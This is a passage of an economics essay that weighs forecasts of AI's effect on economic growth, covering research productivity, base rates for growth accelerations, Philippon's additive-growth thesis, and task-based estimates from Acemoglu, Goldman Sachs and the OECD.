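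But measurement error is unlikely to have hidden an explosion in growth. If the statistics had missed a full percentage point of growth every year, income would have risen 3.9-fold in fifty years instead of 2.4-fold. For growth to have been ten times the recorded rate, income would have had to rise about 3,300-fold. Cowen's example therefore works better as a warning about what to expect from AI. It could change daily life as much as electricity did while official growth stays between 2% and 3%, in which case a forecast of 20% growth would be wrong despite the transformation.

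### Whether new technologies kept growth from falling

One can accept the 2% line and still deny that electricity and computers had no effect on growth. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. Jones (2025) writes growth as a product:

economic growth = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity has been falling because the easier discoveries come first, even as more people and money have gone into research. Jones compares the economy to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. On this view, the steam engine alone, or electricity alone, would soon have run into diminishing returns, and the economy needed each new invention to keep growing at 2%. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones suggests that AI might be the latest great idea that lets 2% growth continue for a while longer.

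*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) provides some quantitative support. Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates. They found that essentially all TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They attribute this to machines improving quickly and people slowly, so that an economy gains mainly by moving work from people to machines. The result is very preliminary, as they acknowledge, and it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks firms had automated at different dates.

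An obvious objection is that this requires an unlikely coincidence. Why should inventions have arrived for 150 years at just the rate needed to cancel the decline? Jones's theory of growth offers an answer, which is that inventions don't arrive from outside. They are what the research effort produces. If the number of people looking for ideas grows at a fairly steady rate, so does the stock of ideas, and electricity and computers are simply what 2% growth consisted of in their time. (Some economists doubt that productivity grows by a steady percentage at all.)

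If this is right, a technology can have a much larger effect on growth than the observed change in growth suggests. Suppose growth would have dropped to 1% without computers but stayed at 2% with them. Computers would then have doubled the growth rate, even though observed growth never changed. AI could likewise double growth relative to a world without it while actual growth stays at 2%. Forecasting output therefore requires comparing growth with AI to growth today, while judging AI's value requires comparing it to growth without AI. The reply supports the view that electricity and computers were important, but it doesn't justify forecasting growth with AI by multiplying today's rate.

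### Which group AI belongs to

The case for grouping AI with the rise of farming and industry rests on how much of the economy AI could affect. Hanson argued that no improvement confined to one sector could bring about a new era, because farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each only a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which produced less than 10% of American output when he wrote. But wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human workers in general would affect nearly the whole economy at once.

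This argument is good, but it comes from economic theory and gets little support from the historical comparison. Neither farming nor steam power replaced human labour in general. Farming fed more people, and industry gave them better tools and a new source of energy. AI that could do every job would be a new kind of event, and the two earlier accelerations show only that growth rates can rise a great deal.

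AI that could do only some jobs would have closer precedents. Machines have been taking over tasks from people for more than 200 years, from weaving to bookkeeping, and American growth has stayed at 2% for the last 150 years. Which past changes are comparable to AI therefore depends on how complete the automation becomes and whether it extends to research. Jones admits that his career has biased him towards expecting 2% growth, but he now thinks AI could raise growth substantially over the next 25 years. In the abstract of the 2026 paper, he calls an acceleration "distinctly possible".

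### A starting probability

Before considering what AI can do, a forecaster might ask how often changes of this kind have sped up growth. A simple formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next case will be a success as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few cases.

| Comparable cases | Cases | Accelerations | Estimate |
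|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, industry, electricity, cars, computers | 5 | 2 | 43% |
| Electricity, cars, computers | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Nine inventions since 1870 that Jones names | 9 | 0 | 9% |

The 43% is too high. Farming and industry are on the list because growth accelerated, and each combined many inventions spread over centuries. A fair list would include the other great inventions of the past 10,000 years, such as writing, iron and printing, and most of those would count as failures. The lower figures are too low because they leave out the only two successes. The nine inventions also overlap, since transistors, semiconductors and personal computers count as three.

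Estimating the chance of an acceleration from how often they have happened avoids having to list inventions, but the result depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. Two accelerations in about 10,000 years would make the chance of another in the next 25 years about 0.5%. Hanson counts roughly 26 doublings since the start of the hunting era, with two accelerations, or one in every 13 doublings. At 3% growth a year, the economy will double about once in the next 25 years, which gives a chance of about 8%. Doublings are probably the better measure, because people try more things each year in a larger economy. However, this method accounts for the possibility that acceleration has stopped for good only to the extent that the past few decades lower the average frequency of accelerations.

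Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy includes a similar argument, which he calls the ignorance perspective. Someone who trusts no detailed theory of growth still knows that growth has sped up a great deal over history, and should therefore give some probability to the chance that it will do so again. But Davidson also finds that income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

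A starting probability of around 10% for a large acceleration in the next few decades seems defensible, and anything from 5% to 20% would be hard to dispute. At 10%, the possibility is too likely to ignore but not likely enough to be the main forecast. The size of the acceleration remains almost entirely uncertain, because the jumps in Hanson's two fits range from about 4 times to about 250 times, and Cotra's factor of ten falls within that range. Evidence that AI can take over nearly all work, including research, should raise the probability, perhaps by a lot. Justifying a probability far above 20% requires explaining how AI changes production and research, because the starting figure already accounts for the historical accelerations.

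## Checking whether productivity growth compounds or adds

The view that an AI revolution would multiply the growth rate assumes that growth is best measured as a percentage. This is right if productivity compounds, meaning that each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached. If productivity instead rises by about the same amount every year, the percentage growth rate shrinks as the level rises, and a historical factor of 2.3 or ten describes only the first years of a revolution.

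Economists have mostly assumed that productivity growth compounds since Robert Solow's work on growth in the 1950s. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, tested this assumption on total factor productivity (TFP) and concluded that new ideas add to productivity instead of multiplying it.

### Two formulas for productivity

Let A be TFP today. If growth compounds at a rate g, expected TFP after t years is

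A × (1 + g)^t

and if growth adds an increment b each year, it is

A + b × t

TFP has no natural unit, so researchers set it to 1 in some base year. Suppose it starts at 1 and grows by 2.5% in the first year under either formula.

| Years from start | TFP, compounding at 2.5% | TFP, adding 0.025 a year | Growth rate when adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2.0% |
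| 20 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 1.25% |
| 60 | 4.40 | 2.50 | 1.0% |

The last column looks a lot like American history since the Second World War. Philippon sets US TFP to 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then, or 2.45% of its 1947 value. Economists have spent decades looking for the cause of the "productivity slowdown", the long fall in the percentage growth rate. On the additive view there is no slowdown to explain in the United States, because the increments haven't shrunk. (This is clearest when better education counts as part of TFP. Without it, the increments drift down slightly.)

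### Forecasts as a test

Over short periods a straight line and a gentle exponential curve are almost the same, so both fit past data well. Philippon therefore judges the two models by their forecasts. He imagines two forecasters in 1983, George, who believes productivity growth compounds, and Daniela, who believes it adds. Each fits a trend to US TFP from 1947 to 1983, about equally well, and extends it to 2019. George's forecast ends up far above actual TFP, while Daniela's stays close to it.

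The result from one starting date could be a fluke, so Philippon repeated the exercise year by year. The forecasters now update their trends as data arrive, giving the latest year a weight of 5%, which makes the estimate about as responsive as a 20-year average. The table gives their typical errors as a percentage of average TFP.

| Data | Forecast horizon | Error if growth adds | Error if growth compounds |
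|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 years | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 years | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 years | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 years | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The additive model did better in all 23 countries. The compounding model's most common error was to extrapolate a run of good years into an upward curve that did not occur.

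Chance could still produce such a result, since growth that compounds will sometimes slow down at random. In a revised version of the paper, Philippon (2023) simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth compounded, with the same average and variability as in the post-war American data. The additive model forecast better in about a quarter of them, but its advantage was as large as in the real data in only 2% of all the histories, and in 4% of those in which growth happened to slow. This is decent evidence against steady compounding, but it falls short of proof.

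### Why output per worker still curves upward

Constant increments in TFP do not mean constant increments in income. When productivity rises, new machines and buildings earn more, so firms install more of them, and workers gain from the extra capital as well as from the better technology. Once investment has caught up, the standard growth model makes output per worker proportional to

A^(1/(1 − α))

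If capital's share of income, α, is again a third, output per worker is proportional to TFP raised to the power 1.5. Raising TFP from 1 to 2 increases output per worker from 1 to about 2.8, a gain of 1.8. Raising it from 2 to 3 increases output per worker to about 5.2, a gain of 2.4. Annual gains therefore keep getting larger, even as the growth rate falls towards zero. Philippon estimates that the annual gain around 2010 was about $1,560 per full-time worker.

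This helps to reconcile additive growth with the 2% line that American income per person has followed since 1870. A curve that bends upward moderately can look exponential. Philippon found that a quadratic curve fits US income per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential does, and that the exponential is off by about $8,000 at the end of the period, or 13% of actual income. An error of that size is hard to see on the logarithmic scale that economists prefer for such charts.

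An earlier paper, *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016), tested income directly. It compared straight lines with exponential curves for GDP per person in 18 rich countries between 1960 and 2013, and the straight line fitted better in most of them. Linear income growth is a stronger claim than Philippon's, since he expects income to curve upward. The two may be compatible, because he predicts output per hour, and the average European worker's hours fell over those decades.

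### The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line cannot describe productivity very far back in time. Between 1890 and 1933, American TFP rose by 0.017 a year, measured with its 1890 level set to 1. Extending that line backwards would put TFP at zero in 1831, so the yearly increments must have been smaller at some earlier time. Philippon proposes that productivity follows a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last.

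A statistical test on US data finds one break between 1890 and 2019, in about 1933. For earlier centuries, Philippon uses data from Britain, which was then the technological leader. Nobody has measured British TFP that far back, so he estimates it by inverting the formula for output per worker, which means raising income per person to the power of two-thirds.

| Break | Country | Increment before | Increment after | Factor | New increment as a share of TFP at the time |
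|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1650 | Britain | about 0 | 0.0014 | undefined | 0.35% |
| About 1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.0058 | 4.1 | 0.82% |
| About 1930 | United States | 0.017 | 0.057 | 3.4 | 3.3% |

(Each country's TFP is 1 in 1890, so British and American increments are not comparable with each other.)

The 1650 break is the least certain because income per person also rises when people work longer hours, and Philippon has no figures for hours. The factor of 4.1 for 1830 matches the fourfold acceleration in Broadberry's series of British output per person.

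The break around 1930 is the surprising one, because electricity and the car did not visibly change the growth rate of income per person. In Philippon's account, they more than tripled the amount added to TFP each year once American industry used them widely. TFP growth jumped from about 1% a year to 3.3%, then fell below 1% by 2019 as TFP grew and the yearly increment became a smaller share of it. On this view, electrification sped up growth, as steam did, but the later decline in the growth rate hid the effect. Computers still produce no break.

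In Philippon's 2023 version, the increment rises about ninefold at the 1930 break, compared with a factor of 3.4 in the purely American data. Most of the difference arises because he used British data before 1930 and American data afterwards. American TFP was already growing about twice as fast as British TFP before the break, so the American factor is safer.

Philippon summarises this in a hybrid model. In most years TFP rises by the same amount as the year before. But each year there is a chance of perhaps 0.5% to 1% that a new general-purpose technology begins an era, which sets a new yearly increment in proportion to the TFP already reached. Growth is therefore additive within an era but compounds from one era to the next, in large, irregular steps.

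### An AI revolution whose growth rate fades

On a scale where 1947 equals 1, American TFP was about 3 in 2020 and rising by about 0.027, or 0.9%, a year. If AI tripled that annual increment to 0.081, growth would jump to 2.7%, just as it would if AI tripled the growth rate. But growth would then slow, because the same increment would be added to a larger total each year. After about 37 years (3 / 0.081), TFP would have doubled to 6 and growth would have fallen to 1.35%.

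| Years from now | No AI: TFP (growth) | Increment tripled: TFP (growth) | Growth rate tripled: TFP (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 (0.90%) | 3.0 (2.7%) | 3.0 (2.7%) |
| 10 | 3.3 (0.83%) | 3.8 (2.1%) | 3.9 (2.7%) |
| 37 | 4.0 (0.68%) | 6.0 (1.35%) | 8.0 (2.7%) |
| 74 | 5.0 (0.54%) | 9.0 (0.90%) | 21.5 (2.7%) |

After 74 years, productivity growth is back at 0.9% a year, although AI still adds three times as much to productivity each year as the old technology would have. Once investment has caught up, output per worker grows about one and a half times as fast as productivity, starting at around 4% a year and falling to 2% after 37 years.

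Additive growth also blurs the line between a level effect and a growth effect. In the example, TFP with AI divided by TFP without it is

(3 + 0.081t) / (3 + 0.027t)

which climbs from 1 towards 3 and never passes it. Both growth rates sink towards zero and towards each other. A permanent tripling of the increment is therefore, in the very long run, a level effect, one that makes TFP at most three times as high as it would have been. If productivity compounds, a permanent tripling of the growth rate has no such ceiling.

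The same arithmetic affects the definitions of transformative AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors require the growth rate to at least triple from today's 0.9%. Tripling the annual increment would meet that minimum at first, but growth would fall below it a year later.

The projected effect of AI again depends on how the past breaks are read. If AI gave TFP the same relative increment that Britain gained around 1830, 0.82% of the current level, growth would be slightly slower than it is now. If AI instead multiplied today's increment by 4.1, the factor from that break, growth would start at 3.7%. For the 1930 break, the two methods give similar results, 3.3% and 3.0%, because American TFP growth just before it was close to today's.

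An early break also raises later GDP much less if growth adds than if it compounds. Philippon asks what would have happened if the American break had come in 1910 instead of 1930. GDP today would be about twice as large if growth compounds, which he finds wildly implausible, and about 15% larger if it adds. The comparison shows how much a forecaster assumes by extrapolating a growth rate for a century, though Philippon's sense of what is plausible isn't evidence.

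### The 2026 comparison

Philippon returned to the question in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026). This Jones is Callum Jones, not the Jones of the 2% line. The paper uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior probability for each model and revise it as data come in. It begins in 1890 with a 90% probability that growth compounds. It then repeatedly uses both models to forecast US TFP ten years ahead, and updates each model's probability according to how much probability its forecast had given to the actual outcome.

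For decades, the data could not show whether productivity growth compounds or adds. Growth before the First World War was too slow for the two models' curves to separate, and neither model predicted the break in trend in the 1930s. The figures for 1909 to 1949 that Solow had barely change the starting probabilities, so his assumption of compounding was reasonable at the time. From the 1970s on, the data increasingly favoured additive growth, and its probability ended close to 100%, even when Jones and colleagues allowed the compounding model two changes of trend and the additive model only one.

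That final probability compares only two models, so it doesn't mean that TFP almost certainly follows a straight line. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a model that curves upward less than the exponential.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected ten-year predictions of American labour productivity since 1992, and the Council of Economic Advisers publishes its own. Converted into TFP, both sets of forecasts mostly agree with the additive model, except for the council's optimistic forecasts for 2017 to 2021. The additive model predicted actual TFP better than the professional forecasters did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

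This support is weaker than it sounds, because a ten-year forecast depends almost entirely on the starting rate rather than on whether growth compounds or adds. At 1.5% a year, compounding gives 16.1% growth over a decade and adding gives 15%. A forecaster who believes in compounding but has lowered the expected rate after years of disappointing growth would make much the same forecasts as one who believes growth adds.

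Abroad, the additive model did better in nearly all of the 23 countries after 1950. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but their table of forecast errors shows Greece instead. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly straight lines, while the Chinese data did not clearly favour either model. In the abstract of the NBER edition, they are more cautious than before, claiming strong evidence only for the United States and describing the international data as consistent with additive growth.

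### Shrinking fluctuations and extra breaks

A few weeks after Philippon's first version appeared, the LessWrong post *Report likelihood ratios* objected that he had never reported how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. By the post's calculation, US data since 1954 are about 50 times as probable if growth adds as they are if it compounds. But nearly all of that advantage comes from the size of the fluctuations and has little to do with the trend. Year-to-year swings in the percentage growth rate have become smaller since the 1950s. The additive model predicts this decline if shocks to TFP keep the same absolute size, because they then shrink as percentages when TFP rises. Once both models allow volatility to decline, the ratio drops to about 1.56. Someone who initially considered the two models equally likely would then give additive growth a probability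 of only 61%.

Jones and colleagues answer part of this in the 2026 paper. They let volatility change over time in both models, and the additive one still did better. Its average squared forecast error, which doesn't depend on how a model treats volatility, was also less than half the other model's. But some of their near certainty probably comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. A surprise in 1975 affects the ten-year forecasts made in each of the ten years before it, and they add up the scores of all those forecasts. They shrink the total to a quarter because they distrust their assumptions about random noise, and this offsets some of the repetition. The American evidence since the war seems to favour additive growth by more than 1.56 to one, but by less than the final probability suggests.

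The objection about earlier centuries is harder to answer. A line with three breaks has eleven adjustable numbers (three dates, four increments and four levels of volatility), while steady compounding has two, so the line was very unlikely to fit worse. When *Report likelihood ratios* gives the compounding model the same three breaks on the long British series, the data are about 3,700 times as probable under compounding as under additive growth. That figure should not be taken literally, and according to the post, a failed search for the best fit or a coding mistake could explain so large a ratio. The result is still a reason not to claim that British growth was additive over the whole period since 1650.

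### Catch-up growth and the timing of breaks

Most of the 23 countries are also poor tests of the additive model because they were catching up with the technological leader. Catch-up growth slows as the gap closes, regardless of how new ideas affect productivity at the frontier. A straight line will therefore predict productivity in such a country better than an exponential curve, which extends the fast growth indefinitely. The increments in these economies were not constant either. Measured relative to US TFP in 1947, the euro area's annual increment fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The US increment rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027. The evidence for additive growth at the frontier therefore comes mainly from about ninety years of US data.

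In The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Jason Crawford found the twentieth-century evidence compelling but objected to the hybrid model. He argued that if growth has sped up over the very long run, breaks should become larger and closer together, whereas Philippon gives them the same small chance every year and has no theory of their size. Philippon's own breaks fit Crawford's pattern, with gaps that shrink from 180 to 100 years and new increments that rise from 0.35% to 0.82% to 3.3% of TFP. But three breaks are too few to establish a trend, and the next one has not come any faster, as more than ninety years have passed since the last break in 1930.

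If we nonetheless assume a constant 0.5% to 1% chance of a break each year, the probability of at least one in the next 25 years is between 12% and 22%. That is close to the starting probability of 5% to 20% for a large acceleration, but a break like those of 1830 and 1930 would be a smaller change. It would multiply the increment by three or four, far less than a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

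### How much the choice matters

Philippon's challenge is strongest for the leading economy within a technological era, where constant increments describe TFP at least as well as a constant growth rate does, and probably better. It is weak across eras, because even his own model makes new increments proportional to the level already reached. A forecaster can therefore still use a historical multiple for growth at the start of an AI revolution. The additional claim that growth will stay at the new rate for decades requires separate support, and the American record since 1930 is evidence against it.

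Whether TFP growth compounds or adds makes little difference when the acceleration is modest and the period is short. When AI triples growth in the example, the two versions of TFP differ by only 3% after ten years. They diverge much sooner in an explosive scenario. Suppose AI raises TFP growth twentyfold, to 18% a year. If growth compounds, TFP rises from 3 to 15.7 in a decade. If AI instead multiplies the annual increment by twenty, TFP reaches 8.4, and its growth rate halves within six years. Additive growth could be explosive for a while, but it would stay explosive only if the increment kept rising.

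Whether productivity growth compounds depends on how ideas build on one another. A microscope that helps chemists find new medicines raises productivity once. For growth to compound, Philippon points out, the medicines would have to help people build better microscopes, which would lead to better medicines, and so on. He thinks computer chips come fairly close to this loop, since the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, although the research needed for each doubling grew enormously. In services, he considers such a loop "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution", which leaves open the case where AI improves the research that produces better AI.

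## Working out when AI gives a one-time gain in output

Most published estimates of AI's economic effect leave that loop out. They count how much cheaper AI will make the work people already do, which gives a one-time gain. The usual method is Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, put it simply: when one part of the economy becomes more productive, total productivity rises by the size of the improvement times the size of that part. For AI, this becomes

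gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's costs in the affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks

If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 1% fewer resources and use the 1% it saves for something else.

The theorem requires competitive markets, so that the price of a task reflects its value. Where monopolies or taxes distort prices, moving workers between jobs brings gains or losses that the formula leaves out. The saving must also be small, because a large one changes the task's share of total costs. The formula takes the list of tasks and all other technology as given.

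### Acemoglu's 0.7%

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of this theorem to the United States over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs. Tasks that AI could take over or speed up make up about 20% of GDP. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within the decade, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of the economy. It cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27%. Since labour accounts for only 53.5% of their value, the total saving on each is about 14%. The whole calculation is

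0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

so TFP rises by about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's 2024 draft had 0.71%, which is what the same calculation gives with a labour share of 57%.

He suspects that even this is too high. The early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, where anyone can tell whether the result is good. AI may save less in work that depends heavily on context, and when he allowed for this, his estimate fell to 0.53%.

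### Which assumption matters most

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original inputs | | | 0.66% |
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
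| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The first two inputs multiply the result by about 6.5 and the other two by about 1.6, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of the economy will use AI, and less about how much AI helps those who use it.

Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of where computer vision would pay for itself, which is weak evidence about language models. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that the same figure is used in an International Monetary Fund estimate for Europe and in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate for the United States. The low figures from these three sources are therefore not independent.

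Goldman Sachs used a different method and estimated a larger gain. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could do about a quarter of American work tasks. In their main case, AI fully displaces 7% of workers, most of whom find slightly less productive jobs, and makes another 63% more productive in their current jobs. This raises productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16% in total over the decade. If this total includes the effect of the investment that normally follows a productivity gain, the underlying TFP gain is about 10%.

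Acemoglu's formula can reproduce that 10%, but only with very different inputs. Raising the exposed share of tasks from 20% to 25% increases the gain only from 0.66% to 0.83%. If firms also use AI for all of those tasks instead of 23% of them, the gain becomes 3.6%. To reach 10%, the saving on labour must also rise from 27% to about 75%. Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu thus roughly agree on how many tasks AI can affect, but differ on how widely firms will use it and how much labour it will save.

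Hatzius and colleagues based the gains for 63% of workers on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity grew two to three percentage points a year faster. Two points for 63% of workers comes to about 1.3 points for the whole economy, so most of the forecast depends on those studies. Hatzius and colleagues conceded that results for older systems were hard to extrapolate. Another problem is that the first firms to adopt a technology are often those with the most to gain from it.

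Their forecast depends most on what AI can do. AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth if it can only skim a short article for the main point, and 2.9 points if it can analyse the cost of medical care at every American hospital. The decade they forecast also differs from Acemoglu's, because theirs starts when about half of businesses have adopted AI. Electric motors and personal computers took about twenty years from their invention to become that widely used.

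Hatzius and colleagues give two global figures that don't obviously fit together. One is extra productivity growth of 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to about 15%. The other is the much-quoted 7% gain in world GDP, or almost $7 trillion, which equals only 0.7 points a year over a decade. They expect poorer countries to benefit later, which may explain part of the gap.

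The same formula can also give large results. In 2026, Korinek and four co-authors published three scenarios for 2030, with TFP gains over six years of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. In the highest scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, spreads to 60% of the cases where firms could use it, and more than doubles productivity where it is used. This adds about 2.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth until 2030.

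### Fast growth that stops

Baily and colleagues found the 7% reasonable and worked out an example for a rich economy. If AI makes cognitive workers, such as lawyers and managers, 30% more productive, and their work makes up 60% of the economy, productivity and output rise by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%.

In their "Level" scenario, this 18% gain arrives over ten years, on top of ordinary productivity growth of 1.5% a year. Since 1.18^(1/10) is about 1.017, AI adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, and productivity grows by 3.2% a year for a decade. Growth returns to 1.5% in year eleven. Their "Level+Growth" scenario permanently adds one more percentage point to annual growth, because cognitive workers also make discoveries and put them into use. The table starts productivity at 100.

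| | No AI | Level | Level+Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 116 | 137 | 151 |
| After 20 years | 135 | 159 | 193 |
| After 40 years | 181 | 214 | 317 |
| Growth in years 1–10 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Growth from year 11 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The lasting point makes the economy 10% larger than in the Level scenario after ten years, and 48% larger after forty.

Nobody could identify the Level+Growth scenario from its first decade alone, because a one-time gain of 30% spread over those ten years would also produce growth of 4.2% a year.

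Summaries of forecasts can also blur the difference between temporary and lasting growth. Cunningham's table lists the Level+Growth scenario as adding 2.8 points to annual growth. That is about right for the first ten years, but 1.8 of those points then disappear. Projecting the full 2.8 points over forty years would put productivity at about 539 instead of 317.

The lasting increase of one percentage point in growth is also larger than Baily and colleagues' reasoning supports. They argue that if the people behind new discoveries become 20% more productive, productivity growth rises by 20%, for instance from 2% to 2.4%. Applying the 30% from their other example to growth of 1.5% gives 1.95%, an increase of 0.45 percentage points.

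### Investment enlarges the gain

Hulten's theorem leaves out the investment that follows a gain in productivity. Suppose AI raises TFP by 10%, which raises output by 10%. If people keep saving the same share of their income, the capital stock will eventually grow by 10% too. Capital's share of income is about a third, so this adds another 3.3% to output. Saving from this extra income adds more capital, which raises output by another 1.1%, and so on. The total gain approaches 15%, or one and a half times the original gain.

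*Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Applying the same ratio to Acemoglu's 0.66% TFP gain gives an output gain of about 1%, near the bottom of his range of 0.9% to 1.6%. If the 18% in the Level scenario refers to TFP, output would eventually rise by about 28%.

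This is still a level effect, because each round of investment adds less than the one before, but the extra gain arrives slowly. If capital wears out at 5% a year and the economy grows by 3%, about half of the gain arrives within 13 years. Growth therefore stays slightly above its old rate for years after AI has stopped improving.

### Slow adoption spreads it out

The annual figures also depend on how quickly firms adopt AI. A gain of 18% adds 1.7 percentage points a year if adoption takes ten years, 0.8 if it takes twenty and 0.55 if it takes thirty, though the total gain is the same. Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani accounted for slow adoption in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. They still expect AI to automate about a quarter of tasks in rich countries eventually, but put its contribution to American growth at only 0.4 points by 2034.

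New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last users join. The extra growth from a one-time gain therefore rises to a peak and then fades. In the Penn Wharton projection, which Cunningham summarises, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Compared with a world without AI, GDP is 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Between 2055 and 2075, AI adds only about 0.03 percentage points a year to growth.

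Growth may dip before it rises. Baily and colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money on new procedures and training. Official statistics include the cost but miss much of what it creates, so measured productivity can fall for a while. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) says gains from AI are hard to detect in national statistics partly because of the need for such investments and uneven adoption.

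### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later estimates mostly use the same formula with better inputs. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated the gains sector by sector in seven large rich countries. Experiments had found gains ranging from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. To avoid relying on the most favorable results, they averaged the three most precise ones and got 30%. They then estimated that AI could speed up 50% to 80% of tasks in fields such as finance and software, but only 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

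They counted a firm as adopting AI only if it uses AI in its core business, not if an employee occasionally drafts an email with it. They projected adoption over ten years at three speeds, based on how electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) and mobile phones (fast) spread. By 2034, between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany would use AI this way. AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. It would add 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where knowledge-intensive services make up less of the economy.

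*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), by four of these economists and a co-author at Harvard, adds the effects of trade. A country that barely uses AI can still gain from cheaper imports, but it can also lose export markets to countries that adopt AI faster. The paper estimates that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026) reports a European Central Bank policymaker's estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to the area's productivity growth over the next decade, or about half that if adoption is slower.

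| Estimate | What grows faster | Extra points a year | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | US GDP | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| European Central Bank | Euro area productivity | 0.3–0.4 | 3–4% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.68 | 7% |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity, Italy and Japan | 0.2–0.8 | 2–8% |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity, US and Britain | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |
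| OECD and Harvard, 2026 | Real income per person, by country | 0.1–0.95 | 1–10% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | 1.5 | 16% |

The Industrial Revolution made the British economy about 2.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been, a gain of 150%. None of these estimates comes close to that within ten years, but some are large compared with recent growth. Labour productivity in the seven countries grew by an average of only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to OECD figures quoted by Conversable Economist. An extra 0.6 percentage points a year would double that rate, but after a decade output would be only 6% larger than it would otherwise be.

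### A fixed list of tasks

The formula cannot produce a lasting rise in the growth rate, whatever inputs a forecaster chooses, because the saving is complete once every firm that can profit from AI has adopted it. Growth would stay higher only if new savings kept arriving. Another 18% every decade, for instance, would keep growth 1.7 points higher for as long as that continued. Whether it happens depends on how AI improves and what people invent with it, both of which the formula takes as given. Acemoglu's 0.7% is therefore no evidence against a lasting acceleration, because his method assumes there won't be one.

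Acemoglu's calculation also limits how large the gain can be. If AI could do every task in the economy and cut labour costs to zero, the product of the four inputs would equal labour's share of the economy, which is less than 60%. A gain of that size over ten years means less than 5% a year of extra growth, so the calculation could not yield explosive growth even if AI replaced all human work. The theorem applies to small savings and is unsuitable for a change that large.

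A forecaster using the same method in 1770 would have badly underestimated steam. Steam engines then mostly pumped water out of mines, so the forecaster would have multiplied the cost of pumping by the likely saving and got a tiny number that left out railways and steamships. Estimates for AI similarly leave out later advances. Even the "expanded capabilities" that the OECD's economists considered were based on an already outdated setup, 2023 language models with extra software built around them.

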